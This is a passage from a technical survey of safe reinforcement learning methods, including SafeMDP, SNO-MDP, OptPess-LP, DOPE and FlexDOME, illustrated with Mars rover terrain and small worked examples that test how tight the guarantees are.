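- **Returnable.** A route leads from the new state back to the states the rover could visit before, and every state along it meets the first condition. The route may take many moves.

States that meet all three join the set the rover may visit. The rover chooses its next target from the *expanders*, which are states in that set where a measurement equal to the upper bound would show that some new state is safe. It picks the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, drives there by the shortest safe route and takes a measurement. It then updates the model and repeats these steps until no expander has a gap wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

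On a hillside, safety depends on the direction of travel, because a rover can drive down a slope that it can't climb. SafeMDP handles this by treating each move as a separate state. The grid below shows how returnability works on such terrain. Its squares are one metre wide, with heights in centimetres. The rover can descend any slope but can climb at most 47 centimetres from one square to the next, a slope of 25 degrees.

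| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | A: 0 | B: 20 | C: 90 |
| **Centre** | D: −30 | E: −90 | F: −160 |
| **South** | G: −60 | H: −70 | I: −150 |

Suppose a measurement gives the exact height of a square and lets the model predict the heights of adjacent squares to within 10 centimetres. The rover starts on A and measures it. It can then add B, because the climb there is at most 30 centimetres, and D, because the climb back is at most 40. After measuring both, it rules out C, which is at least 60 centimetres above B. It could safely roll down into E from either B or D, but the climb back would be at least 100 centimetres to B and at least 50 to D. The rover stays away from E because there is no known way out.

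The rover continues from D to G, where the climb back is at most 40 centimetres. A measurement at G shows that H is at most 20 centimetres lower, so H joins the set. E joins at the same time, because the climb from E to H is at most 40 centimetres and the rover can get back to A through H, G and D. F and I never join, because every climb out of them is at least 60 centimetres. The final set contains six of the nine squares.

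Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole area it can safely reach, up to the accuracy ε. They describe this as the first proof of complete exploration under a safety limit for a learner that moves between states. The proof's bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of the area and at least quadruples when ε is halved. The bound doesn't count the driving between measurements, which can be long because the most uncertain expander may be on the far side of the explored ground.

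### The rover on real elevation data

The rover experiment used a patch of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, divided into squares one metre wide, with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. The modelled rover, NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and Turchetta and colleagues set the threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin. They compared SafeMDP with two versions of it that were each missing one part, a method with no safety limit, and a rover that moved at random. Each ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe move.

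| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, with no unsafe move |
| Without the returnable condition | Soon got stuck, with no safe route to its next target |
| Without the search for expanders | Made no unsafe move but explored only a small part of the area |
| Without the safety limit | Drove over the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
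| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The version without the returnable condition failed even though every move obeyed the slope limit. The version without expanders always measured the most uncertain safe move, even when the result could not expand the area it could safely explore.

The experiment shows what each part contributes, though only on one patch of terrain, and the proof does not cover it. The theorem requires a margin of √β standard deviations on each side of the prediction, where:

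β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of measurements, B bounds the square of the smoothness norm, and γ measures how much one could learn from the trials. For 525 measurements and a 1% chance of failure, β exceeds 385,000 even if γ is only 1, so the bounds would extend more than 600 standard deviations on each side, and no rover could move under them. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives 1.4 standard deviations. They describe this as aiming for safety in each round separately instead of over the whole run. They also had to tune the model's other settings so that the rover would explore while staying safe.

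### When to stop enlarging the safe set

SafeMDP maps safe ground regardless of whether it is worth visiting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a reward that the rover must also discover, such as the scientific value of each place. Its method, SNO-MDP, first enlarges the safe set as SafeMDP does. It then maximises an optimistic estimate of the reward within that set, so the rover no longer has to consider uncertainty about safety while it pursues reward.

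A rover that maps all the safe ground first may spend most of its time on places it will never need. Wachi and Sui therefore proposed a stopping test called ES². The test assigns the lowest plausible reward to every place in the current safe set, and the highest plausible reward to every place outside it that might still prove safe. If the best policy under these rewards stays inside the safe set, nothing outside can be worth the effort, and the rover stops surveying. For example, the rover stops if the reward is at least 6 inside the safe set and at most 5 outside, but continues if the reward outside could be 8.

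ES² keeps the proof that the final policy is close to the best safe one, but it assumes that all the doubtful ground is safe. A more practical version, P-ES², weights the reward of each place outside the safe set by the probability that the place is safe. If a place with a reward of up to 8 has a 50% chance of being safe, it counts as 4, and the rover stops exploring. P-ES² has no proof of near-optimal reward. Neither test affects safety, because the rover stays within the safe set with both.

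Wachi and Sui ran the methods on a Martian grid of 40 by 30 squares with randomly generated rewards and a slope limit of 25 degrees. P-ES² earned 81% of what a rover with full knowledge of the terrain and rewards would have earned, and ES² earned 78%. SNO-MDP without early stopping earned 49%, and SafeMDP, which ignores reward, earned 34%. None of them made an unsafe move. The three versions of SNO-MDP differ mainly in when they end the survey, so surveying for longer than necessary can reduce the reward earned from about 80% to 49%.

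### Slipping wheels, rough ground and the starting point

SafeMDP and SNO-MDP both assume that every move takes the rover exactly where intended, which is doubtful given the rover's specifications. Moldovan and Abbeel limited climbs to 5 degrees because the rover slips on anything steeper, while Turchetta and colleagues allowed 25 degrees based on the same engineering guide. A rover that slips may slide into a square it has not shown to be safe, or fail to climb a slope on its only way home.

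Some later methods relax the assumption. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) handles moves with fixed but unknown destinations, and *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) allows moves whose outcomes are both unknown and random. Complete safety is impossible when breakdowns are random, because a long enough series of faults can break any fixed limit. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar* (2023), which models a solar-powered rover that suffers faults at a known average rate, therefore maximises the probability of reaching a safe region, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy does.

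The smoothness assumption is also strong on rocky ground. In the SafeMDP experiment, the model assigned a correlation of about 0.5 to the heights of two points 14.5 metres apart, which suits a broad slope but not a field of boulders. The elevation data have a resolution of one metre, so the simulation could not include cracks or rocks narrower than that. Slope also does not indicate whether the ground is soft enough to trap a wheel.

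The rover needs an initial set of safe places with safe routes between them. Like SafeOpt, it can't cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one, so if steep slopes ringed the landing site, it couldn't reach the plain beyond.

### Lower computing cost

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take eight times as long. This is a problem for a rover with a small on-board computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaced the Gaussian process with a local average. Its method, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps the three conditions and the two phases of SNO-MDP.

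In its simplest form, the method estimates the safety of a square as the average of all measurements taken within a distance λ of it. The computer stores a few running totals for each square. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby squares, so an update takes the same time however many measurements came before. With n nearby measurements, noise of size s and N squares on the map, the true value lies within this distance of the average:

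Lλ + (s/n) × √(1 + n) × √(2 ln(2N√(1 + n)/δ))

The first term allows for differences between the square and its neighbours, and the second for measurement noise. The formula requires the Lipschitz constant L but not the smoothness norm, which is hard to determine for SafeOpt. However, more data reduce only the second term. With the settings from the Mars experiment below, the margin is 0.35 after one measurement and 0.12 after 25, and it can never fall below 0.08. For comparison, the slope limit is 0.55, the tangent of 29 degrees.

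Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, using ES², on a Martian grid of 40 by 40 squares, one-sixth of them unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing for the survey phase and 35 seconds for the reward phase, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 and 76 seconds. CoLSAFE-MDP had no safety violations, and SNO-MDP had one during its survey. CoLSAFE-MDP's final policy had a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for SNO-MDP. On a smaller artificial grid, the two methods reached similar rewards and neither violated the safety limit.

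CoLSAFE-MDP's saving in computing time is convincing because it follows from how the method stores its data. The claim that it finds nearly three times as many safe squares as SNO-MDP is doubtful. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 safe squares for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the whole grid has only 1,600 squares, and they do not explain the discrepancy. ES² also ends the survey early by design, so a smaller safe set is partly expected.

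The safety guarantee on Mars is uncertain as well, because Murali and colleagues took L = 0.08 from the artificial grid instead of deriving it from the terrain. With that value, the proof applies only if the ground takes at least seven squares to steepen from level to 29 degrees.

The method also needs more rounds of measurement than SNO-MDP, a drawback that Murali and colleagues acknowledge. An extra round takes a fraction of a second in simulation, but a real rover has to drive to each target, so a method that saves computing time could still use more of the rover's interaction budget.

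## Keeping every training episode within the limit

SafeMDP assumes that every move takes the rover to the intended place. Guarantees also exist for moves with random and unknown outcomes, provided that there are few states and actions and the learner can try each of them many times. Suppose there are S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each. The learner starts without knowing the rewards, the costs or the transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each possible next state after taking an action in a given state. Before each episode it picks a policy π, whose expected total cost C(π) must not exceed the limit d. The reward and the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, so the total cost of an episode is at most H.

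"Zero violation" here means that every policy the learner uses has an expected cost within the limit d. A single episode's cost can still exceed d by chance.

### Optimism about reward and cost alike

Even when all the probabilities are known, planning under a cost limit takes a special method. An ordinary planner works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state. With a cost limit this fails, because whether a policy can afford an action in one state depends on the costs it incurs in others. The standard solution is to plan with probabilities instead. Let q(s, a, h) be the probability that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a. Then:

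J(π) = Σ q(s, a, h) × reward(s, a, h)

C(π) = Σ q(s, a, h) × cost(s, a, h)

Both sums are linear in q, so the best q can be found by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear score under linear conditions. The conditions are the cost limit and the rule that the probability of being in a state must equal the total probability of arriving there. In each state, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability equal to its share of that state's q.

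*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) combined this kind of planning with exploration. Its method, OptCMDP, uses past episodes to estimate every reward, cost and transition probability, with confidence bounds. It then looks for the policy with the best possible result under any transition model that fits the data, assuming the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost for each action.

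Using low cost estimates never excludes the best policy from the search, because a policy that respects the limit still does so when its cost is underestimated. But the learner also accepts policies that might break the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a policy has an estimated cost of 0.5, give or take 1. The learner may use this policy, and if its true cost is 1.4, every trial breaks the limit until the low end of the estimate rises above 1.

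With high probability, the regret and total constraint violation of OptCMDP over K episodes grow at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, running four times as many episodes doubles the bound on total violation and halves the bound on average violation per episode. The limit on average violation therefore tightens as training continues, but the proof does not establish when the learner will stop breaking the constraint.

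### How OptPess-LP stays within the limit

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces OptPess-LP, a method that keeps the optimism about reward but switches to pessimism about cost. It requires a safe baseline policy whose expected cost b is below the limit d, leaving a safety margin m = d − b. The learner has to know b or an upper bound on b that is below d.

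For each state, action and step, the learner counts its visits N and computes a confidence width:

w = √(Z/N), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ)

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure. The learner then adjusts its averages of past rewards and costs:

optimistic reward = average reward + (1 + SH)(1 + 4H/m) × w

pessimistic cost = average cost + (1 + SH) × w

In the cost formula, the 1 allows for error in the average cost. The SH allows for error in the transition probabilities, because each of the S probabilities may be wrong by w, and arriving in the wrong state can change the later cost by up to H.

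The learner runs the baseline until the baseline's expected cost, calculated with the pessimistic costs, falls below (d + b)/2, halfway between its true cost b and the limit d. From then on, the learner uses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d. At first, only policies close to the baseline qualify, but more do as visits accumulate and the widths shrink.

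Liu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy used in any of the K episodes exceeds the limit. The argument is short. If all the confidence bounds hold, the added cost is at least as large as the combined errors in the costs and transitions, so a policy's true cost can't be higher than its pessimistic cost. The regret is at most of the order of:

(H³/m) × √(S³AK)

Another term in the regret bound hardly grows with K, so the regret grows at the same √K rate as OptCMDP's. However, the bound is inversely proportional to the safety margin.

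### Where the safety margin enters the proof

The margin m first affects how long the learner has to run the baseline. In each of those episodes, the baseline's pessimistic cost exceeds its true cost by at least m/2, so over n such episodes the excess totals at least nm/2. But the widths shrink with every visit, so the total excess can grow only like √n. Together, these bounds keep n below a constant divided by m², so halving the margin quadruples the bound on the time spent on the baseline.

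The margin also determines how much the learner has to exaggerate rewards. An optimistic learner has low regret because its estimate for the policy it picks is at least as high as the true reward of the best policy. Pessimism about cost breaks this argument, because it may exclude the best policy. Liu and colleagues repaired it with a mixture that runs the best safe policy with probability γ and the baseline otherwise. If the best policy's pessimistic cost exceeds its true cost by g, the mixture is certain to be allowed when:

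γ = m/(m + 2g)

With g = 0.5, the learner can run the best policy half the time if the margin is 1, but only 9% of the time if the margin is 0.1. To make up for the reward that the mixture loses, the learner multiplies its exploration bonus by the factor 1 + 4H/m from the formula above. The larger bonus makes it overrate poorly known policies for longer, which puts the m in the denominator of the regret bound.

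### An example with 100,000 episodes

Take 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, with a limit of 2, a baseline cost of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05. This is a tiny problem with a generous margin. For 100,000 episodes, Z is the logarithm of 128 billion, or about 25.6, and the pessimistic cost of a step is:

average cost + 101 × √(25.6/N)

The learner may leave the baseline when the baseline's pessimistic cost is below 1.5. The baseline's true cost is 1, so once the averages are accurate, the additions over 10 steps must total less than 0.5, an average of less than 0.05 per step. That requires about 104 million visits.

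The learner can visit a given state and action at a given step only once per episode, so N can't exceed 100,000. Even if the baseline always passes through the same states and takes the same actions, the addition after 100,000 visits is still 1.6 per step, or 16 per episode. No episode can cost more than 10, so the baseline's calculated cost is impossibly high, and the learner never leaves the baseline.

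A longer run slightly widens the bounds, because Z grows with K. The learner would need about 134 million episodes to leave the baseline, or about 1.4 billion if the baseline spread its visits evenly over all ten states at every step.

The theorem still holds in this example. The baseline is safe, so there is no violation. The regret bound also holds, but it is uninformative, because it comes to 20 million, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a learner that earned nothing would have a regret of at most 1 million over 100,000 episodes.

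Safe learning on ten states may take far fewer than 100 million episodes in a particular environment, because Liu and colleagues chose constants that make the proof work for every possible environment. If each observed total cost lies between 0 and 10, averaging the totals from 100,000 baseline episodes would give the baseline's cost to within about 0.04 with 95% confidence. The method adds 16 because it allows separately for the worst-case error at every step and in every transition. An engineer could shrink the widths until the learner started to explore, but the proof would no longer apply, just as SafeOpt's proof doesn't apply when users fix β at 2.

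### Learning without a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues also designed a method for a learner that has no baseline. OptPess-PrimalDual knows only that some policy has expected cost b, below the limit, and has to find such a policy itself. It uses a Lagrange multiplier λ and replaces the limit d with a stricter one, d − εₖ, where the safety margin εₖ shrinks from episode to episode. After episode k it updates the price on cost:

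λ ← λ + estimated cost + εₖ − d, with λ never below zero

The cost estimates are optimistic, so all the caution comes from εₖ. This method is also easier to compute, because with a fixed weight on cost the learner can plan by ordinary backward induction.

The regret is again of order √K/m, and the total violation stays below a constant however many episodes follow, but that constant can be very large. In the ten-state example, εₖ is about 525 in episode 100,000, although the limit it is meant to tighten is 2. εₖ takes roughly 170 billion episodes to fall to half the baseline's margin, where the main part of the proof begins. The bound allows the largest possible violation, 8, in every earlier episode, for a total of more than a trillion.

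OptPess-LP is given a known safe policy, which it can use to gather its first data without breaking the limit. OptPess-PrimalDual has no such policy, so it must run policies of unknown cost from the first episode, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks the limit early on.

### DOPE and tighter bounds

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept returning to the baseline for long stretches. Their own method, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration (DOPE), is just as pessimistic in principle but adds a second kind of optimism. OptPess-LP plans with the average transition probabilities, whereas DOPE chooses a policy and a transition model together. It may pick any model that fits the data, so it favours models in which promising states are easy to reach.

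A favourable model could underestimate a policy's cost. DOPE therefore adds enough to each cost to cover the difference between the chosen model and the true one. It also uses tighter confidence bounds, which are narrow for transitions that almost always or almost never happen. Together these changes reduce the regret bound by a factor of √S.

Bura and colleagues compared the methods in three small simulations, with 20 runs each. The learner moved around a ring of three states, managed the buffer of a video stream, or restocked a shop's inventory. OptCMDP had low regret but broke the limit in all three. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke it. While DOPE ran the baseline, its regret grew steadily, and then it flattened towards the √K rate. OptPess-LP's regret did not flatten this way within the episodes shown. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret only moderately. The simulations had at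 most 21 states, so they are weak evidence about larger problems.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tightened the analysis again with DOPE+. The proof for DOPE assumes that at every step an error in the transition model could change the later cost by the full H. Yu and colleagues used the fact that the uncertainty can't be that large at every step of the same episode, which removes a factor of √H. They also found a small flaw in the earlier proof, which requires that DOPE's added costs never rise from one episode to the next. These costs can rise, but a slightly different formula fixes the proof.

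The table applies the three bounds to the ten-state example, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Regret bound | Regret bound for 100,000 episodes | Episodes on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/m | 20 million | 40 million |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/m | 6.3 million | 4 million |
| DOPE+ | H²·⁵S√(AK)/m | 2 million | 400,000 |

Even without a cost limit, no method can guarantee regret below the order of H¹·⁵√(SAK), which is about 63,000 in the example. If the margin is a fixed share of H, the regret bound for DOPE+ is larger than this lower bound by only a factor of √S.

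The missing constants can reverse the order of the table. The cost that DOPE+ adds to each step includes this term:

10,000 × H²S² × ln²(HSAK/δ) / (N − 1)

In the example, this comes to about 420,000 per step after 100,000 visits, compared with 1.6 for the whole addition in OptPess-LP. The learner would need more than 400 billion visits before it could leave the baseline. Yu and colleagues report that DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE and no violations over 200,000 episodes of a three-state simulation. With the printed constant, the added cost in that simulation would have stayed above 100,000 per step, so they presumably used a smaller constant. The simulation supports the design of DOPE+ but doesn't test the guarantee.

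### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Another weakness of the constant bound for OptPess-PrimalDual is that it applies to the signed sum of C(πₖ) − d, so episodes below the limit cancel those above it. Efroni and colleagues contrast this sum with the sum of only the positive differences, which later papers call *strong* or *hard* violation.

Lagrange multipliers can keep a learner alternating between episodes that exceed the limit and episodes that stay under it. In the gas turbine example, where the limit is 1, the controller runs the turbine hard at a cost of 4 when λ is below 1, and gently at no cost when λ is above 1. A hard episode raises λ by three times the step size and a gentle one lowers it by one times the step size, so the controller settles into a cycle of one hard episode and three gentle ones. Over the cycle, the average cost is exactly 1 and the average reward is the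 highest possible for that average cost. But the cycle never ends, and every hard episode in it exceeds the limit by 3.

Signed regret has the same problem, because episodes that break the limit can lower it. For OptPess-LP and DOPE, signed and unsigned regret are equal, because a learner that uses only safe policies can't do better than the best safe policy.

Efroni and colleagues proved strong bounds for OptCMDP, but only signed bounds for their two methods based on multipliers. They suspected that this gap came from the methods themselves, and left open whether it could be closed. The question matters because many practical algorithms, including those that train neural networks, use multipliers.

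Zuo, Wang and He (2026) trace the progress since then in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. In 2023, Müller and colleagues obtained a strong bound for a multiplier method that needed a known safe policy. In 2024, Müller's group and Kitamura's group removed that requirement by *regularisation*, which adds two terms to the learner's score. One favours policies with some randomness, so the turbine controller shifts gradually from running hard to running gently as λ rises, instead of switching abruptly. The other restrains the multiplier. The controller can then settle close to the policy that, in every episode, runs hard with probability 1/4 and has an expected cost of 1.

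The drawback was slow learning, with bounds on strong regret and strong violation of K⁰·⁹³ for Müller's method and K⁶ᐟ⁷ for Kitamura's. In 2025, papers by Stradi and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues lowered both bounds to √K, but their convergence guarantees cover only the average of the policies used, so the last policy may still be bad. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) stresses that guarantees for the last policy, called *last-iterate* guarantees, are a separate requirement.

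Zuo and colleagues' method, FlexDOME, adds a shrinking safety margin to the regularised method. OptPess-PrimalDual also has a margin, but that method's margin only has to offset the total violation over all episodes. FlexDOME's margin shrinks no faster than the learner's errors, so once learning is under way it covers the error in each episode separately. The strong violation then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, and the strong regret is of order K⁵ᐟ⁶.

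| Multiplier method | Strong violation | Strong regret | Increase in episodes that halves the bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K⁰·⁹³ | K⁰·⁹³ | 20,000-fold |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | K⁶ᐟ⁷ | K⁶ᐟ⁷ | 128-fold |
| Stradi and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | √K | √K | 4-fold |
| FlexDOME, 2026 | Nearly constant | K⁵ᐟ⁶ | 64-fold |

FlexDOME gives up speed for safety. It needs 64 times as many episodes to halve its bound on average regret, while the 2025 methods need four times as many. It doesn't need to be given a safe policy, but it does need a cap on the multiplier, and that cap depends on how far below the limit some policy can stay. Someone must therefore know that a safe policy exists and roughly how safe it is. Keeping the total violation nearly constant also still allows violations in early episodes, so the learner needs a safe baseline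 policy if even one unsafe policy would be unacceptable.

### Limits that the learner has to discover

The methods so far take the limit as given. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider cases where the limit is unknown, such as self-driving on unfamiliar roads or dosing a new drug. In their model, a policy must reach a minimum safety score, and the learner gets only noisy readings of that minimum as it acts.

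Their method, SPOT, averages the readings from a recent share of the episodes, such as the latest half, so that old readings gradually drop out. It then computes a confidence bound around the average. The pessimistic version treats the required score as being at the top of that range, and the optimistic version treats it as being at the bottom. For each state, action and step, the width of the bound is:

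√(4H² ln(MSAHK/δ)/N), but never more than H

M is the number of separate limits, and N counts the visits within the recent share. With the figures from the ten-state example and a single limit, the learner has no useful estimate of the minimum at a given state, action and step during the first 82 visits. It takes 8,200 visits to narrow the estimate to within 1.

Both regret and violation grow like √K, the same rate as with a known limit. However, Zuo and He use signed sums, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. FlexDOME avoids this cancellation, and its strong violation stays nearly constant even when the learner has to estimate the limit, provided that the limit's average doesn't change over time or depend on the state or action.

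Both methods require the environment to supply readings of the limit. A car can read speed signs on an unfamiliar road, but a doctor testing a new drug may learn the highest safe dose only from a patient's reaction to too much. Neither guarantee helps in that case, because getting the reading causes the harm that the limit should prevent.

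## Collecting data first and choosing the policy afterwards

OptPess-LP and its successors are designed to earn reward in every training episode. Often, though, an engineer has a fixed number of test runs and cares only about the policy they produce. The learner can then use every run to gather information.

In *reward-free exploration*, the learner collects data before it knows the goal. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) describes two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner collects episodes without seeing any rewards or costs. In the planning phase, it receives the rewards and costs for those episodes and computes a policy from the data. The data have to be good enough for planning with any reward and cost, so that a turbine operator could explore once and later compute one policy for a cost limit of 1 and another for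 a limit of 0.5.

The exploration method they use, VI-Zero, puts the learner's own uncertainty in place of the reward. For episodes of H steps, it scores each action in each state as follows:

uncertainty = β + expected uncertainty at the next step, but never more than H

The bonus β for an action in a given state shrinks each time the learner takes that action there, and an untried action has the maximum score, H. In every state the learner takes the action with the highest score. Because the score includes uncertainty at later steps, the learner will pass through familiar states to reach an action it has never tried.

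### From exploration data to a policy within a limit

Because planning is harder with a cost limit than with a single reward, Miryoosefi and Jin turn the problem into a series of single-reward problems. The user picks a target reward and a cost limit, and the method looks for a policy that meets both:

1. Explore with VI-Zero and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Choose a weight a for reward and a weight b for cost, and compute the policy with the highest value of a × reward − b × cost.
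3. Run this policy for one episode and record its total reward and cost.
4. Raise the weight of whichever total missed its target, and lower the weight of whichever beat it, in proportion to the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The final policy picks one of the computed policies at random at the start of each episode.

In the turbine example, running hard earns 10 at a cost of 4, and running gently earns 6 at no cost. Suppose the targets are a reward of at least 7 and a cost of at most 1. Running hard has the higher score whenever a is greater than b. A hard episode's reward and cost are both 3 above their targets, so a falls three steps and b rises three steps. A gentle episode's reward and cost are both 1 below their targets, so each weight moves one step back. As with the Lagrange multiplier, the method settles into one hard episode for every three gentle ones, and the final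 policy meets both targets exactly.

If the user had asked for a reward of 8, no policy could have met both targets. The closest policy runs hard in three-eighths of episodes and misses each target by 0.5. The method therefore finds the highest reward the limit allows by trying a target, checking whether it is achievable, and halving the range of possible targets each time.

For one cost limit, the main term in the number of episodes is H⁴SA/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted error. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and an error of 1, that is 400,000 episodes. Almost all of them are used for exploration, since steps 2 to 4 of the method need only about H²/ε², or 100. The best direct method needs fewer episodes by a factor of H, but it requires the rewards and costs to be known during exploration.

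The guarantee has two gaps. The final policy may exceed the limit by ε, and no limit at all applies during exploration.

### The price of never exceeding the limit

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much more data the learner needs if the final policy may not exceed the limit at all. In their setting each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so with γ = 0.9 the total reward or cost is at most 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

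final policy may exceed the limit by ε: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

final policy may not exceed the limit: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

In both cases the reward is within ε of the best possible. The safety margin ζ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy.

The margin between the safest policy's cost and the limit matters because cost estimates contain errors, so a learner that must not exceed the limit has to aim below it. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost exactly equal to the limit, while the safest policy earns nothing and costs 1 less. To aim 0.1 below the limit, the learner can run the safest policy in 10% of episodes, which lowers its average reward by 1. If the safest policy costs only 0.2 less than the limit, the learner has to run it in half of all episodes, which lowers its average reward by 5.

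To keep this loss below ε, the learner has to estimate costs to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ instead of ε. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so the extra precision requires 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as many samples, which is the ratio of the two bounds. If the learner is allowed to slightly exceed the limit, it avoids this loss, and its bound is the same as for a problem with no cost limit.

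The table compares the bounds for 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1.

| Requirement on the final policy | Safety margin ζ | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| May exceed the limit by 1 | Any | 40,000 |
| May not exceed the limit | 5 | 160,000 |
| May not exceed the limit | 1 | 4 million |
| May not exceed the limit | 0.1 | 400 million |

Vaswani and colleagues proved that no method can do better on the hardest problems, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The learner does not need to know the margin ζ beforehand, because it can estimate ζ to within a factor of two from about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) further samples, or 40,000 for a margin of 1.

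These figures are for a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action. A query at full fuel and heavy humming counts the same as any other, and the learner does not have to reach that state first. On a real turbine, the steps needed to reach it and any damage to the turbine would also count.

Later papers extend the result but keep the dependence on the margin. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers several limits at once and measures a policy's margin by the limit it comes closest to breaking, so a policy with margins of 2 and 0.1 counts as having a margin of 0.1. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the analysis to large problems with a linear structure but still uses a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward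 MDPs* (2025) proves that the number of samples again grows as 1/(ε²ζ²) when the learner maximises its average reward per step.

### Exploring within a limit

Without a simulator, the learner has to visit states to learn about them. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, ask how many more episodes reward-free exploration takes if the expected cost of every policy it uses must stay within a limit. They assume the learner knows the cost of each action in each state, but not the transition probabilities, and has a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is at least κ below the limit. They scale rewards and costs so that each totals at most 1 per episode.

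The SWEET method calculates for each policy an uncertainty U, the largest error the learned model could make in predicting that policy's total reward or cost. As in OptPess-LP, the learner starts by running only the baseline. In SWEET, it does this until the baseline's predicted cost plus its U is more than κ/2 below the limit. After that, a policy is allowed if its predicted cost plus its U is within the limit, and the learner runs the allowed policy with the highest U instead of the one with the highest optimistic reward. Exploration stops when U is small for every allowed policy.

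The learner also needs information about policies it was not allowed to run, because the final policy may be subject to a different limit. The proof gets this by mixing a risky policy with the baseline. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.2, the baseline's expected cost is 0.1 and the risky policy's is 0.9. Ignoring uncertainty, a mixture that follows the risky policy in one episode out of eight has an expected cost of exactly 0.2, so it is allowed. The mixture's U is at least an eighth of the risky policy's, so when exploration stops, the risky policy's U is at most eight times the stopping threshold.

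SWEET may choose such mixtures, though it does not construct them as a separate step. They count as safe only because the limit is on expected cost.

Let Δ be the margin of the safest possible policy, and suppose the same limit applies throughout. Without constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes are:

no limit: HS²A/ε²

limit during exploration only: (HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

limit during exploration and on the final policy: (HS²A/Δ²) × (1/(ε²Δ²) + 1/κ²)

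The phrase "nearly no additional" in the title is accurate if the margins are treated as constants. The bounds then grow with the number of states, actions and steps, and with the required precision, just as they do without a limit. But the margins can change the bounds greatly. The table shows the bounds for 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and an error of 0.1, assuming that the baseline is the safest policy, so that κ = Δ.

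| Where the limit applies | Episodes, margin 0.5 | Episodes, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Exploration only | 1.7 million | 80 million |
| Exploration and final policy | 6.5 million | 4 billion |

Part of the increase, a factor of 1/Δ², also appears in the strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues when costs are on this scale, although their learner has a simulator. The rest comes from exploring within the limit. These bounds are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer episodes.

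Huang and colleagues have a second version for problems with too many states to count. It takes random actions at two steps of an episode, each with probability κ/6, and reserves part of the baseline's margin to cover the added risk. In this version, a small κ also scales up the main term of the bound, so learning precisely takes much more data when the baseline is close to the limit.

### Choosing the best option under a limit

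In simpler problems with no states, researchers can measure more directly how much harder safety constraints make learning. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) considers a scientist who wants to find the most effective of several drugs. Each trial gives one drug at one dose and yields noisy measurements of its effect and toxicity. The scientist knows a low safe dose of each drug but not the highest safe dose. The best drug is the one with the greatest effect at its highest safe dose.

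Wang and colleagues first assume that effect and toxicity rise in proportion to the dose. Let rᵢ be the effect of drug i per unit of toxicity, r⋆ the same ratio for the best drug, and gᵢ the difference between their effects at the highest safe doses. With a measurement noise of 1 and a permitted error probability of δ, the expected number of trials is at least:

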